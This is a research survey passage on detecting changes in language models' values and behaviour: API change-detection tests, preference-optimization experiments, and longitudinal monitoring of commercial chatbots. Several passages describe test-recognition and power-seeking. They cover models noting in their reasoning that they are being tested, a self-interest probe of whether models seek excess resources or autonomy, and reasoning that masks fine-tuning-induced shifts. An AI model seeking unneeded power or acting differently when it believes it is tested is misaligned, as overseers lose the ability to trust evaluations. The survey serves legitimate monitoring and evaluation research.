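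Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the odd and sometimes unreadable text that models produce while reasoning. They measure a model's distance from human language instead of from an earlier version. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, with human language as the first argument, averaged over prompts. They compare this with the measure of forgetting in *RL's Razor*, because a model with high drift has in effect forgotten how to write like a person.

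They prove that reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below a fixed limit. With such a reward, the text before the answer can change to any extent without lowering the reward. Similarly, on value questions, a reasoning model could give exactly the same final answers as its predecessor while the whole-text KL between the two models became very large.

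Sullivan and Koller couldn't calculate drift directly, because nobody knows the probabilities of human language. Instead, they tested how well three other models could guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. For the Llama and Gemma models they trained, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen, which could solve many of the problems before training, showed almost no difference.

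### Tests that need only the text

Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive replies. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) list what a provider can change without changing the model's name, including the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, hardware and serving software. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" that is meant to identify the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints for six model names over two months and found that none of the names referred to a stable configuration, even those with a fixed date.

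A common way to compare two sets of texts is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two texts. If the model hasn't changed, an old reply should be as similar to a new reply as to another old one. The formula is:

MMD = average similarity within old replies + average similarity within new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new replies

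Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a simple string kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token and fills up the shorter text with blanks. Suppose the old version answers a question with "Yes I agree" or "Yes I do". The table shows the MMD for two possible successors, with similarity given as the share of four positions that match:

| New replies | Similarity within old | Similarity within new | Similarity between old and new | MMD |
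|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No I disagree" and "No I don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Well yes I agree" and "Well yes I do" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.50 |

Adding "Well" to the start of an answer moves every other word by one position, so the words no longer line up with those in the original. This harmless change produces three times as much distance as a complete reversal of opinion.

Gao and colleagues designed the string kernel to check whether a company serves the model it advertises, and it does this well. They tested it on continuations of short Wikipedia passages, comparing original models with altered ones. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which nudges the choice of words so that software can recognize the text later. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the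 chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints through which companies offered access to four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. By MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test is too old to describe today's providers, but it showed that an outsider could run such an audit for less than a dollar.

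### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

The log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" and compares the probabilities of the next token. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14, compared with $146 for the string-kernel test. It is also more sensitive. It detected the removal of a thousandth of the weights, while the string-kernel test reliably detected removal only when about half were gone. Its main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities.

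Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so the causes are mostly unknown.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieve similar sensitivity without log probabilities. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. To find them, they send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first token.

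Near-ties are useful because a low temperature magnifies tiny differences. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the log probability of one by 0.01 relative to the other. At temperature 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge sample to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to over 99.99%, so a few answers are enough to detect the change.

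The test uses five border inputs with three answers to each, and costs about $2.20 a year to run hourly. It scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning, where 0.5 is chance. It found eight lasting changes in 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints. One provider's public log confirmed one of them, a redirect from a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, take almost the opposite approach and collect thousands of long texts. They had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. (The Wasserstein distance adds up these gaps instead.)

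To measure the test's sensitivity, they gradually replaced texts from one OpenAI model with texts from its successor. The smallest replacement they could detect consistently was 3% of 11,000 texts. With 22,000 texts, they detected a 2% replacement 84% of the time. Word count was the most sensitive feature, which isn't surprising, because the successor's texts were about 2.7 times as long. At the GPT-4.1 prices used for the other tests, 11,000 texts of the successor's length would cost roughly $37.

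| Test | Data for one sample | Cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a string kernel | About 10 replies to each of 25 prompts | $146 a year for hourly sampling | 42 steps of fine-tuning |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 sets of log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling | 1 step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | 3 first tokens for each of 5 prompts | $2.20 a year for hourly tests | 1 step of fine-tuning |
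| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on text features | 11,000 texts | About $37 per sample | 3% of texts from another model |

The fine-tuning steps in the table aren't equivalent, since each of the 42 steps used about 24 training examples and each single step used one.

### What a positive result means for value questions

These tests respond to technical changes as well as to new training. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* with a measure closely related to MMD. They hosted models themselves, had a monitor send 800 short requests every hour, and made one change at a time. The monitor raised an alarm at the next check when they replaced the serving software but kept the model, and when they quantized the weights. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the monitor flagged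 a commercial endpoint, and the provider confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed.

Other studies contain similar cases. One of the 37 changes found by log-probability tracking was probably a superficial change in how the endpoint turned tokens into text, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test companies that resell access to models. They ask each company's model for random choices of letters, numbers or colours. An audit takes 250 requests and costs at most about five cents. For some models, a minor change to the settings was enough to fail the test, although the model was the same. The researchers note that the test can't distinguish a substituted model from other changes, such as an added search tool.

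The tests can also detect new training that has nothing to do with values. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. The size of the distance isn't a good guide to how much a difference matters. When they compared how well different providers' models wrote code, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps.

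A positive result therefore shows that something changed, but the answers to value questions may not have. Technical changes can also affect those answers. The border-input paper reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks and degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Anyone who measured the model's values during that time might have mistaken the faults for a shift in its views.

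Border inputs are another reason not to rely on flipped answers at temperature zero. If a model is almost evenly split between "yes" and "no" on a value question, that question is a border input, and running the model on a new graphics card could alone flip the answer.

### Is sensitivity what a first alarm needs?

Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. But they argue that any systematic change can make research harder to reproduce, and that a cheap, sensitive test is a good "first line of defense" that can trigger a closer investigation.

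This argument is strong when alarms are rare. The 37 alarms average 0.86 per endpoint per year. Following up one alarm with V-PRISM would take 2,750 replies, at five per question. At 300 tokens per reply, that costs about $10 at GPT-4.1 prices, plus the cost of sorting the answers. Running the questionnaire every month would cost about 14 times as much as running it after each alarm, and could still miss a change for weeks.

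The argument is much weaker for unstable endpoints, because near-constant alarms don't help in deciding when to ask the value questions again. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm on nearly every check of one provider's version of the model Kimi K2, but raised none for the endpoint run by the model's developer.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting real changes. A false alarm in this sense is one raised when the outputs haven't changed at all, but for someone interested only in values, a correctly detected hardware switch is a false alarm too. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because it screens out small changes rather than irrelevant ones. The monitor could miss a light round of fine-tuning on political questions and still be triggered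 by new serving software. Every detection method in the log-probability study had difficulty with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning technique that makes very small changes to a model's weights.

The monitor can also raise no alarm when answers to value questions have changed. If a provider adds a filter that replaces answers about abortion with a neutral statement, the model's response to the letter "x" will stay the same. The best solution is probably to include some value questions among the monitor's prompts. Where an endpoint returns log probabilities, a question with lettered options needs only one token of output and costs a fraction of a cent. The first token may not match the model's full answer, but a shift in its probabilities is at least a change in how the model responds to a value question.

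## Experiments that follow a model's answers through training

Tests on commercial models can show that a model's answers changed, but rarely why. Researchers who train a model themselves know what data it saw and can repeat the training with one thing changed. They can learn what caused a shift, how much of that cause is needed to produce it, and whether their measure detects a change they know they made. But they have to work with small models (3 to 9 billion parameters in the main experiments here) and deliberate changes, whereas a provider's update usually changes many things at once in a much larger model.

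### Stances at every checkpoint

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two each from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and put the 550 V-PRISM questions to every saved checkpoint. GPT-4o labeled each of the five answers to a question as support, neutral or oppose. The team averaged GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels by topic, instead of using only the most likely label. Two of the authors checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

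A second classifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers. The average "JSD" between the two classifiers' probabilities was 0.07. If this is a divergence in nats, it is more than twice the 0.026 between versions A and B, so switching classifiers halfway through training would be unwise.

The team reports two measures. Drift magnitude is the signed change in one stance's average probability on a topic between two checkpoints, usually the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point.

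The three drift magnitudes for a topic add up to zero, apart from rounding, because the three probabilities add up to one at each checkpoint. Half the sum of their absolute values is the total variation between the two checkpoints' average stance distributions. In one training run, the probabilities for abortion changed by +0.07 for support, −0.13 for neutral and +0.06 for oppose, so the total variation is (0.07 + 0.13 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.13. The average total variation per question is at least this large, because opposite movements on different questions cancel in the topic average.

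Drift time is harder to interpret, because it has a value even when a stance hardly moves. In another run, the probability of supporting the death penalty changed by 0.00, but its drift time was 1.00, the highest possible value.

### Fine-tuning sets most of the stances

For supervised fine-tuning, the team used two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. After training on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave neutral answers about immigration much more often, with a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. The run had about 6,000 steps and a checkpoint every 500, so the shift was nearly complete by the first checkpoint.

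The same base model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration (+0.15) but hardly more neutral (+0.01). These differences match the training data. Among the examples most similar to the V-PRISM questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

The team also examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals, for which the classifier had no separate category. Much of the shift toward "neutral" may therefore have come from the model learning to decline such questions rather than to weigh both sides.

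The experiment shows that the choice of dataset caused the difference, since the base model and the questions were the same. It doesn't show which feature of the dataset was responsible, because WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca and comes from a different source.

### Preference optimization moves stances when the data differ in stance

The team then continued training the fine-tuned models with three methods:

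- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make such answers more likely. It uses the KL penalty described earlier.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting checkpoint as a baseline.
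- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the baseline, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that these methods cause little or no drift with standard preference data. Converting their drift magnitudes for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, into total variation gives a more mixed picture:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
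|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

"Little or no drift" fairly describes PPO on abortion but not SimPO on climate change, where about a quarter of the probability moved, mostly from neutral to support. In the Olmo 3 7B study described earlier, preference optimization also changed value scores noticeably, mainly because the model refused less.

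The team attributes the small shifts to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take a similar stance and differ in style. They call the difference in stance the value gap. To test this, they had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labeled the supportive answer as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. The table shows the effect on the WildChat-trained Llama 3 3B's answers about abortion.

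| Method | Change in "support" when supportive answers were preferred | Change in "oppose" when opposing answers were preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |

The swapped labels make this experiment convincing. Both sets of runs used the same prompts and answers, so only the choice of preferred side can explain why DPO moved the model almost completely in one direction or the other.

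The team attributes PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and confirmed that a smaller penalty lets stances move further. But PPO was much less stable when it started from models trained on Alpaca. When opposing answers were preferred, it raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54, versus 0.31 for DPO. The paper's appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, almost certainly because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model these numbers describe.

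### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment with OpinionQA, varying only the share of each opinion in the data. They chose questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

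For the two parties, this left 200 questions. The team rephrased 100 of them in 25 ways each for training and held out the other 100 to test whether the effects spread to new questions. They built eleven versions of the training data, raising the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. All eleven used the same prompts.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five training paths. Each path began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or with both in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt eight times, and training reinforces the answers whose reward is above the average of the eight. Only the mixture in the last stage varied, because all earlier stages used a balanced mixture.

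The team's agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first group's most common answer, out of those that match either group's. A score of 0.5 means that the model's answers match each group's equally often. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the agreement score is 0.85, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

The amplification figures below are averages over the three models and the three pairs of groups. The last column comes from a separate experiment on removing preferences.

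| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training (points) | Amplification on other questions (points) | Lopsided or balanced starting models that no mixture could bring to 0.5 (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | at most 6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | at most 6 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | 17 |
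| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | 10 |

On the covered questions, the models amplified the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. On the other questions, their answers still shifted toward the more common opinions, but in 43 of the 45 combinations they shifted less than the mixture did.

### Is the amplification real?

Some of this amplification comes from the scoring, because the agreement score counts only each model's most likely option. Suppose a model trained on a 70/30 mixture reproduces it exactly, giving the Democratic answer to every question with probability 0.70. The Democratic answer is then always the most likely one, so the agreement score is 1.0 and the model appears to amplify the mixture by 30 points.

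Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with full answer distributions. If W is the normalized Wasserstein distance averaged over the questions, the new score is:

agreement = ½ + (W(model, group 2) − W(model, group 1)) / (2 × W(group 1, group 2))

The triangle inequality keeps this score between 0 and 1. As with top answers, the models amplified the imbalance on covered questions, and their scores on the other questions levelled off toward both ends of the mixture range. But amplification was smaller than with top answers for all five paths, and fell most for fine-tuning alone. The ranking of the paths can also change with the choice of score.

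This check doesn't completely rule out the scoring explanation, because each group is divided. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans answer "yes" to a question, and the model from the previous example answers "yes" with probability 0.70. The model is 0.15 from the Democrats and 0.25 from the Republicans. The difference of 0.10 equals the distance between the two groups, so the score is again 1.0. Liu and colleagues note that the two parties' distributions are similar on many questions. Comparing the probability the model gives each answer with that answer's share of the training data would be a more direct test.

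The team's confidence figures suggest that DPO, at least, makes models more one-sided than their data. Confidence is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. A model that exactly reproduced a balanced mixture would have a confidence between 0 and 0.57, depending on the number of options. Models trained on such a mixture had a confidence below 0.25 after fine-tuning alone, about 0.7 after fine-tuning and DPO, and over 0.9 after fine-tuning, DPO and then GRPO.

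High confidence may also explain why DPO followed by GRPO amplified the last mixture so little. If all eight answers to a prompt are the same, they get nearly the same reward, which gives GRPO almost no training signal.

When the team instead trained and tested the models with written reasoning before each answer, the agreement score roughly followed the mixture. A model's answers still moved toward the more common opinions, but generally without amplification.

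### How hard a learned preference is to remove

The experiment in the table's last column began with eleven fine-tuned versions of each model, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. The team then tried to bring each one back to an agreement score of 0.5. A second round of supervised fine-tuning always worked, with a mixture that was 40% to 60% Democratic.

DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started. A strongly Republican model needed data with a clear majority of Democratic answers to reach 0.5. With DPO followed by GRPO, about half of the starting models never reached 0.5 with any mixture. The path that amplified new data least therefore also preserved old preferences most.

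A small divergence between checkpoints from before and after a training stage may mean that the data were balanced, or that the method couldn't shift a strong preference the model already had.

Models with similar answers can also differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues tested Llama models that favoured Democratic answers after two training stages. When they added an instruction to ignore the question and give the Republican answer, 39% of the Democratic answers flipped in models whose first stage had been balanced, compared with 2% in models whose first stage had favoured Republicans. But when they halved the change that the second stage had made to the weights, 13% of the answers flipped in the models with a balanced first stage and 59% in those with a Republican one. Comparing answer distributions under ordinary conditions would miss these differences.

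Preferences also spread through data that contained no opinion questions. The team trained small "student" models on the Llama models' answers to ordinary reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions. Students whose teachers favoured opposite groups ended up 1 to 6 points apart in agreement score on average. This gap is small compared with the 63 points between their teachers on covered questions, but it had the same direction for every training path, task and student model. A developer therefore can't rule out a shift in values just because the training data contain no opinions.

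The study's most serious problem appeared when the team reversed the order of the options. In most cases the effect reversed too, so that more Democratic training data made the models' answers more Republican. The models had apparently learned which number to give, and the number now stood for the opposite opinion. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect, drastically for some paths. The results show how these methods respond to imbalanced data but are weak evidence about values. Shuffling the options during training might have prevented the problem.

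### Known doses of harmful advice

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) requires a questionnaire to show no shift when a model hasn't changed and to respond correctly to known changes. Kaplan produced the known changes by fine-tuning two models on different doses of harmful data. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Each training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, and the dose was the share of subtly harmful answers, from 0% to 100%.

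The main baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice, not the original model. Any fine-tuning can change a model's answers, so this comparison shows how much of the change comes from the harmful advice. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with reasoning off.

The most informative questions were about self-interest. They test whether a model declines options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. There were 30 questions, each in six wordings, and Llama 3.3 70B classified the replies. Only declining counted as aligned. With two categories, a fall in the aligned rate from 97% to 85% is a total variation distance of 0.12. Because hedging counted as not aligned, a move from hedging to openly seeking more power would not affect the result.

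To measure the noise floor, Kaplan had every model answer all the questions twice. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time depended on how varied the answers were:

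| Model | Approximate aligned rate on self-interest | Smallest detectable change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | about 3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 6.5 to 8 |
| Llama | 63% | 8 to 11 |

A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 at 95% and 0.23 at 63%. Scores near the top of the scale therefore vary less between measurements, but they also have almost no room to rise, so the test could hardly detect an improvement.

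Random errors by the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from the models' own variability. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier. Detecting a 5-point change in the two noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

### The same weights, with and without reasoning

The next table shows the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in points, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

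| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning off, Qwen's answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data rose. With reasoning on, they barely moved until that share reached 90%. At 75%, the same model's answers shifted by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. Medical advice followed the same pattern. At 75%, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

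The result at 75% with reasoning on had a 90% confidence interval of −2.9 to +0.9 points, so Kaplan could rule out a change of more than 3 points within that comparison. However, some of these models ran on different servers, and the original model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers.

It also matters that Kaplan discarded replies that reached the token limit before giving an answer and made the model try again. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. At the 75% dose, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning, 5 points after 256 tokens and 4 points after 4,096. Reasoning still masked most of the change, but a small part became detectable.

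Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training influence its answers again. Finally, reasoning moves all the models toward the top of the scale, where they can't differ as much, though this can't account for a 30-point gap.

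One experiment suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. The model's own reasoning reduced the shift from 23 points to 5, while replacing it with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence reduced the shift only to 15. At the 75% dose, the classifier rated the model's reasoning as aligned 95% of the time, just like its answers, which suggests that the model was not hiding bad intentions.

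The reasoning setting can therefore matter more than the choice of distance when comparing versions. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. Testing only the default setting would have shown a total variation of 0.01 for a model whose direct answers had shifted by 0.30.

An average over many topics can also hide a change. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of questions, the overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, too little to detect, while the rate for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions, because when a topic is chosen for its large shift, part of that shift is often due to chance. On the new questions, the rate fell by 12 points.

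### Do a constant classifier's biases cancel?

Kaplan argues that detecting change doesn't require a classifier more capable than the model it judges. Subtracting the score before an update from the score after it cancels any biases the classifier has, as long as they are the same both times.

This is true of a constant offset, as the formula for classifier errors showed, but missed answers still shrink the measured change. In a check on answers of known quality, Kaplan's medical classifier labelled all the correct answers as safe but recognized only 77% of the harmful ones. If it did equally well on the models' own answers, the true rate of harmful advice from Qwen at the full dose with reasoning off would be 0.54 / 0.77, or 70%, rather than the measured 54%.

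The argument also depends on the biases staying the same when the model changes. Kaplan cites the test of each model against itself as direct evidence, but that test can't show whether the classifier treats a retrained model's answers the same way.

A better test is to exclude replies that misunderstood the question, which the classifier sorted into a category anyway. When Kaplan did this, removing 24% to 30% of Llama's paired replies and 10% to 17% of Qwen's with reasoning off, the large shifts remained. Qwen's fall at the 75% dose, for example, went from 30 points to 27.5. But an apparent 5-point improvement from fine-tuning on correct advice shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A constant classifier therefore seems good enough for measuring large changes, but not changes of a few points.

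### Questions that look like tests

This method fails if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently, however good the classifier is. Two language models rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test instead of a real user, and gave an average of 6 out of 7. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not shift more or less than answers to the others.

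That is only mildly reassuring, since nearly all the questions looked like tests and Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt instead of the training data. On 75% of the questions, the original Qwen model then mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, yet its self-interest answers stayed within 1 point of those it gave after correct exchanges. Talk of being tested doesn't seem to explain the shifts in the fine-tuned models, but none of these models had a reason to hide a change.

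## What has been observed in released models over time

Researchers who study released models repeat the same questions over weeks or years and try to work out afterwards why the answers shifted.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) recounts that they found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions, and that OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it had updated them. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and Kaplan gives the rates at which the answers changed as 2.8% and 7.0%. Both models are long outdated, but later studies still need a same-version baseline like this, and several lack one.

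### A month of presidential scores

The most detailed short-term record is Vasilyev's. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, five chatbot configurations scored US policies through their ordinary chat interfaces, giving 16,500 scores in total. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. They rated the long-term effect on the US population of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms, from 1 to 5.

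The measure is the average absolute difference between two scores for the same item. Both runs on a given day listed the items in the same random order, which changed daily.

| Two scores from one configuration for the same action | Gemini and Claude (points) | Mistral (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, same order | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 25 days apart, different order | 0.46 to 0.62 | about 1.0 |

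Most of the increase for Gemini and Claude came overnight, in the jump of 0.08 to 0.20 points that Vasilyev attributes to the new order of the items. The jump occurred for every configuration, and one more day of news can hardly change a judgement about a law passed in 2010. The jump depended little on how far an item had moved in the list, so the chatbots seem to have reacted to the rearranged prompt as a whole rather than favouring early or late positions.

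Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. For the reforms it grew even less, or not at all. Two different models asked on the same day typically differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the actions, so switching chatbots usually changed a score more than waiting a month did. (The two Opus settings differed by only 0.38, about as much as each differed from itself.)

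### From average differences to the energy distance

An average absolute difference is positive even when nothing has changed, because two answers from the same version often differ. Versions A and B from the question about scarce jobs show how misleading this can be:

| Pair of answers | Average absolute difference (steps) |
|---|---|
| Two from A | 1.20 |
| Two from B | 1.32 |
| One from A and one from B | 1.32 |

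On average, an answer from A is no further from an answer from B than two answers from B are from each other. Someone who used only B's own variation as a baseline would conclude the versions were the same.

The solution is to subtract the variation within both versions. If X and X′ are two independent answers from one version, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and E means the average, then:

energy distance = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

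For A and B, this is 2 × 1.32 − 1.20 − 1.32 = 0.12. The energy distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Some papers report its square root, which is 0.35 here, so it helps to check which version a paper uses. The energy distance has the same structure as the MMD used to compare whole texts, but with differences in place of similarities.

On an ordered scale with equal steps, the energy distance is also twice the sum of the squared gaps between the cumulative probabilities. The gaps between A and B are 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, which again gives 2 × (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.12. The Wasserstein distance adds the same gaps without squaring them, which gives 0.40. Squaring makes the energy distance less sensitive to many small gaps and more sensitive to a few large ones.

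Unlike the four common measures, the energy distance can be estimated without bias from as few as two answers per version, as long as the two within-version averages never compare an answer with itself. An unchanged model then scores zero on average, with some estimates above zero and some below. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise.

Vasilyev reports the average differences separately and doesn't combine them, but subtracting the same-day differences from the consecutive-day differences gives a rough energy distance of 0.16 to 0.40 between one day and the next. Nearly all of this probably comes from the order of the items, because the same-day runs shared an order and so don't include that variation.

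The difference between consecutive days is a fairer baseline for the month because it includes a change of order. If we assume that the models hardly change overnight, the energy distance over the remaining 24 days is 0.12 to 0.28 for Gemini and Claude. Reordering the list therefore had at least as large an effect as several weeks of drift. Running two different orders on the same day would have separated the two effects properly.

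### Three changes behind unchanged names

Even this slow growth may not be gradual drift. Only five pairs of days are 25 days apart, and in two of them Opus 5 was behaving unusually on the earlier day. This unusual behavior was one of three changes that Vasilyev found in the services.

The largest change was at Mistral. On September 27 the company moved the account to a new interface, where Mistral doesn't state which model the Think option uses. The average absolute action score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Its scores also became more consistent from run to run and moved closer to those of the other chatbots.

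Mistral's daily average scores show a single step, at the switch from the old system to the new one. Every pair of its scores 25 days apart compares the two systems. After adjusting for item order, the energy distance between them is roughly 0.6, several times that of the other chatbots. A curve of average differences over the month makes the step look like steady drift, because days further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the switch.

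Claude Sonnet 5 changed for only six days. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it normally gave January 2026, but on those days it gave August 2026. Its comments were also about 16% longer, and its average score for the reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67. On a day in the middle of this period, it gave January again and its comments returned to their usual length. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but this pattern suggests that Anthropic was serving two configurations under one name. The scores for presidential actions hardly changed, so a questionnaire with only those items would probably have missed the change.

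Opus 5 was more neutral on five of the seven days before September 22. The share of actions it scored as zero rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with 0.2% to 2.5% on other days. The shift ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The cause is unknown, as neither Opus 5's stated knowledge date nor its published system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message) had changed.

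Vasilyev found these five days by looking at the data, so testing them against the rest is unfair. Comparing all nine days before the release with all the days from the release onward avoids this problem. Eleven of the 12 quantities examined still differed at the 5% level, even though four of the nine days were ordinary and diluted the effect.

### Political questions over several months

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some of the models could search the web. The study combined 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the voting process with 22 prompt variations, producing more than 12,000 prompts. Some variations added a detail about the user, such as "I am a Democrat".

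To compare free-text answers over time, researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The answers changed both gradually and in abrupt steps. Some steps coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild, but they persisted across questions. An embedding also reflects style and factual content, so the embeddings can change even if the values don't.

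The most useful part of the design is that it separates questions whose answers should follow the news, such as who is likely to win, from questions whose answers should stay the same throughout the campaign. If answers to the second kind shift, the cause is more likely to be an update to the model or its safeguards than an event in the campaign.

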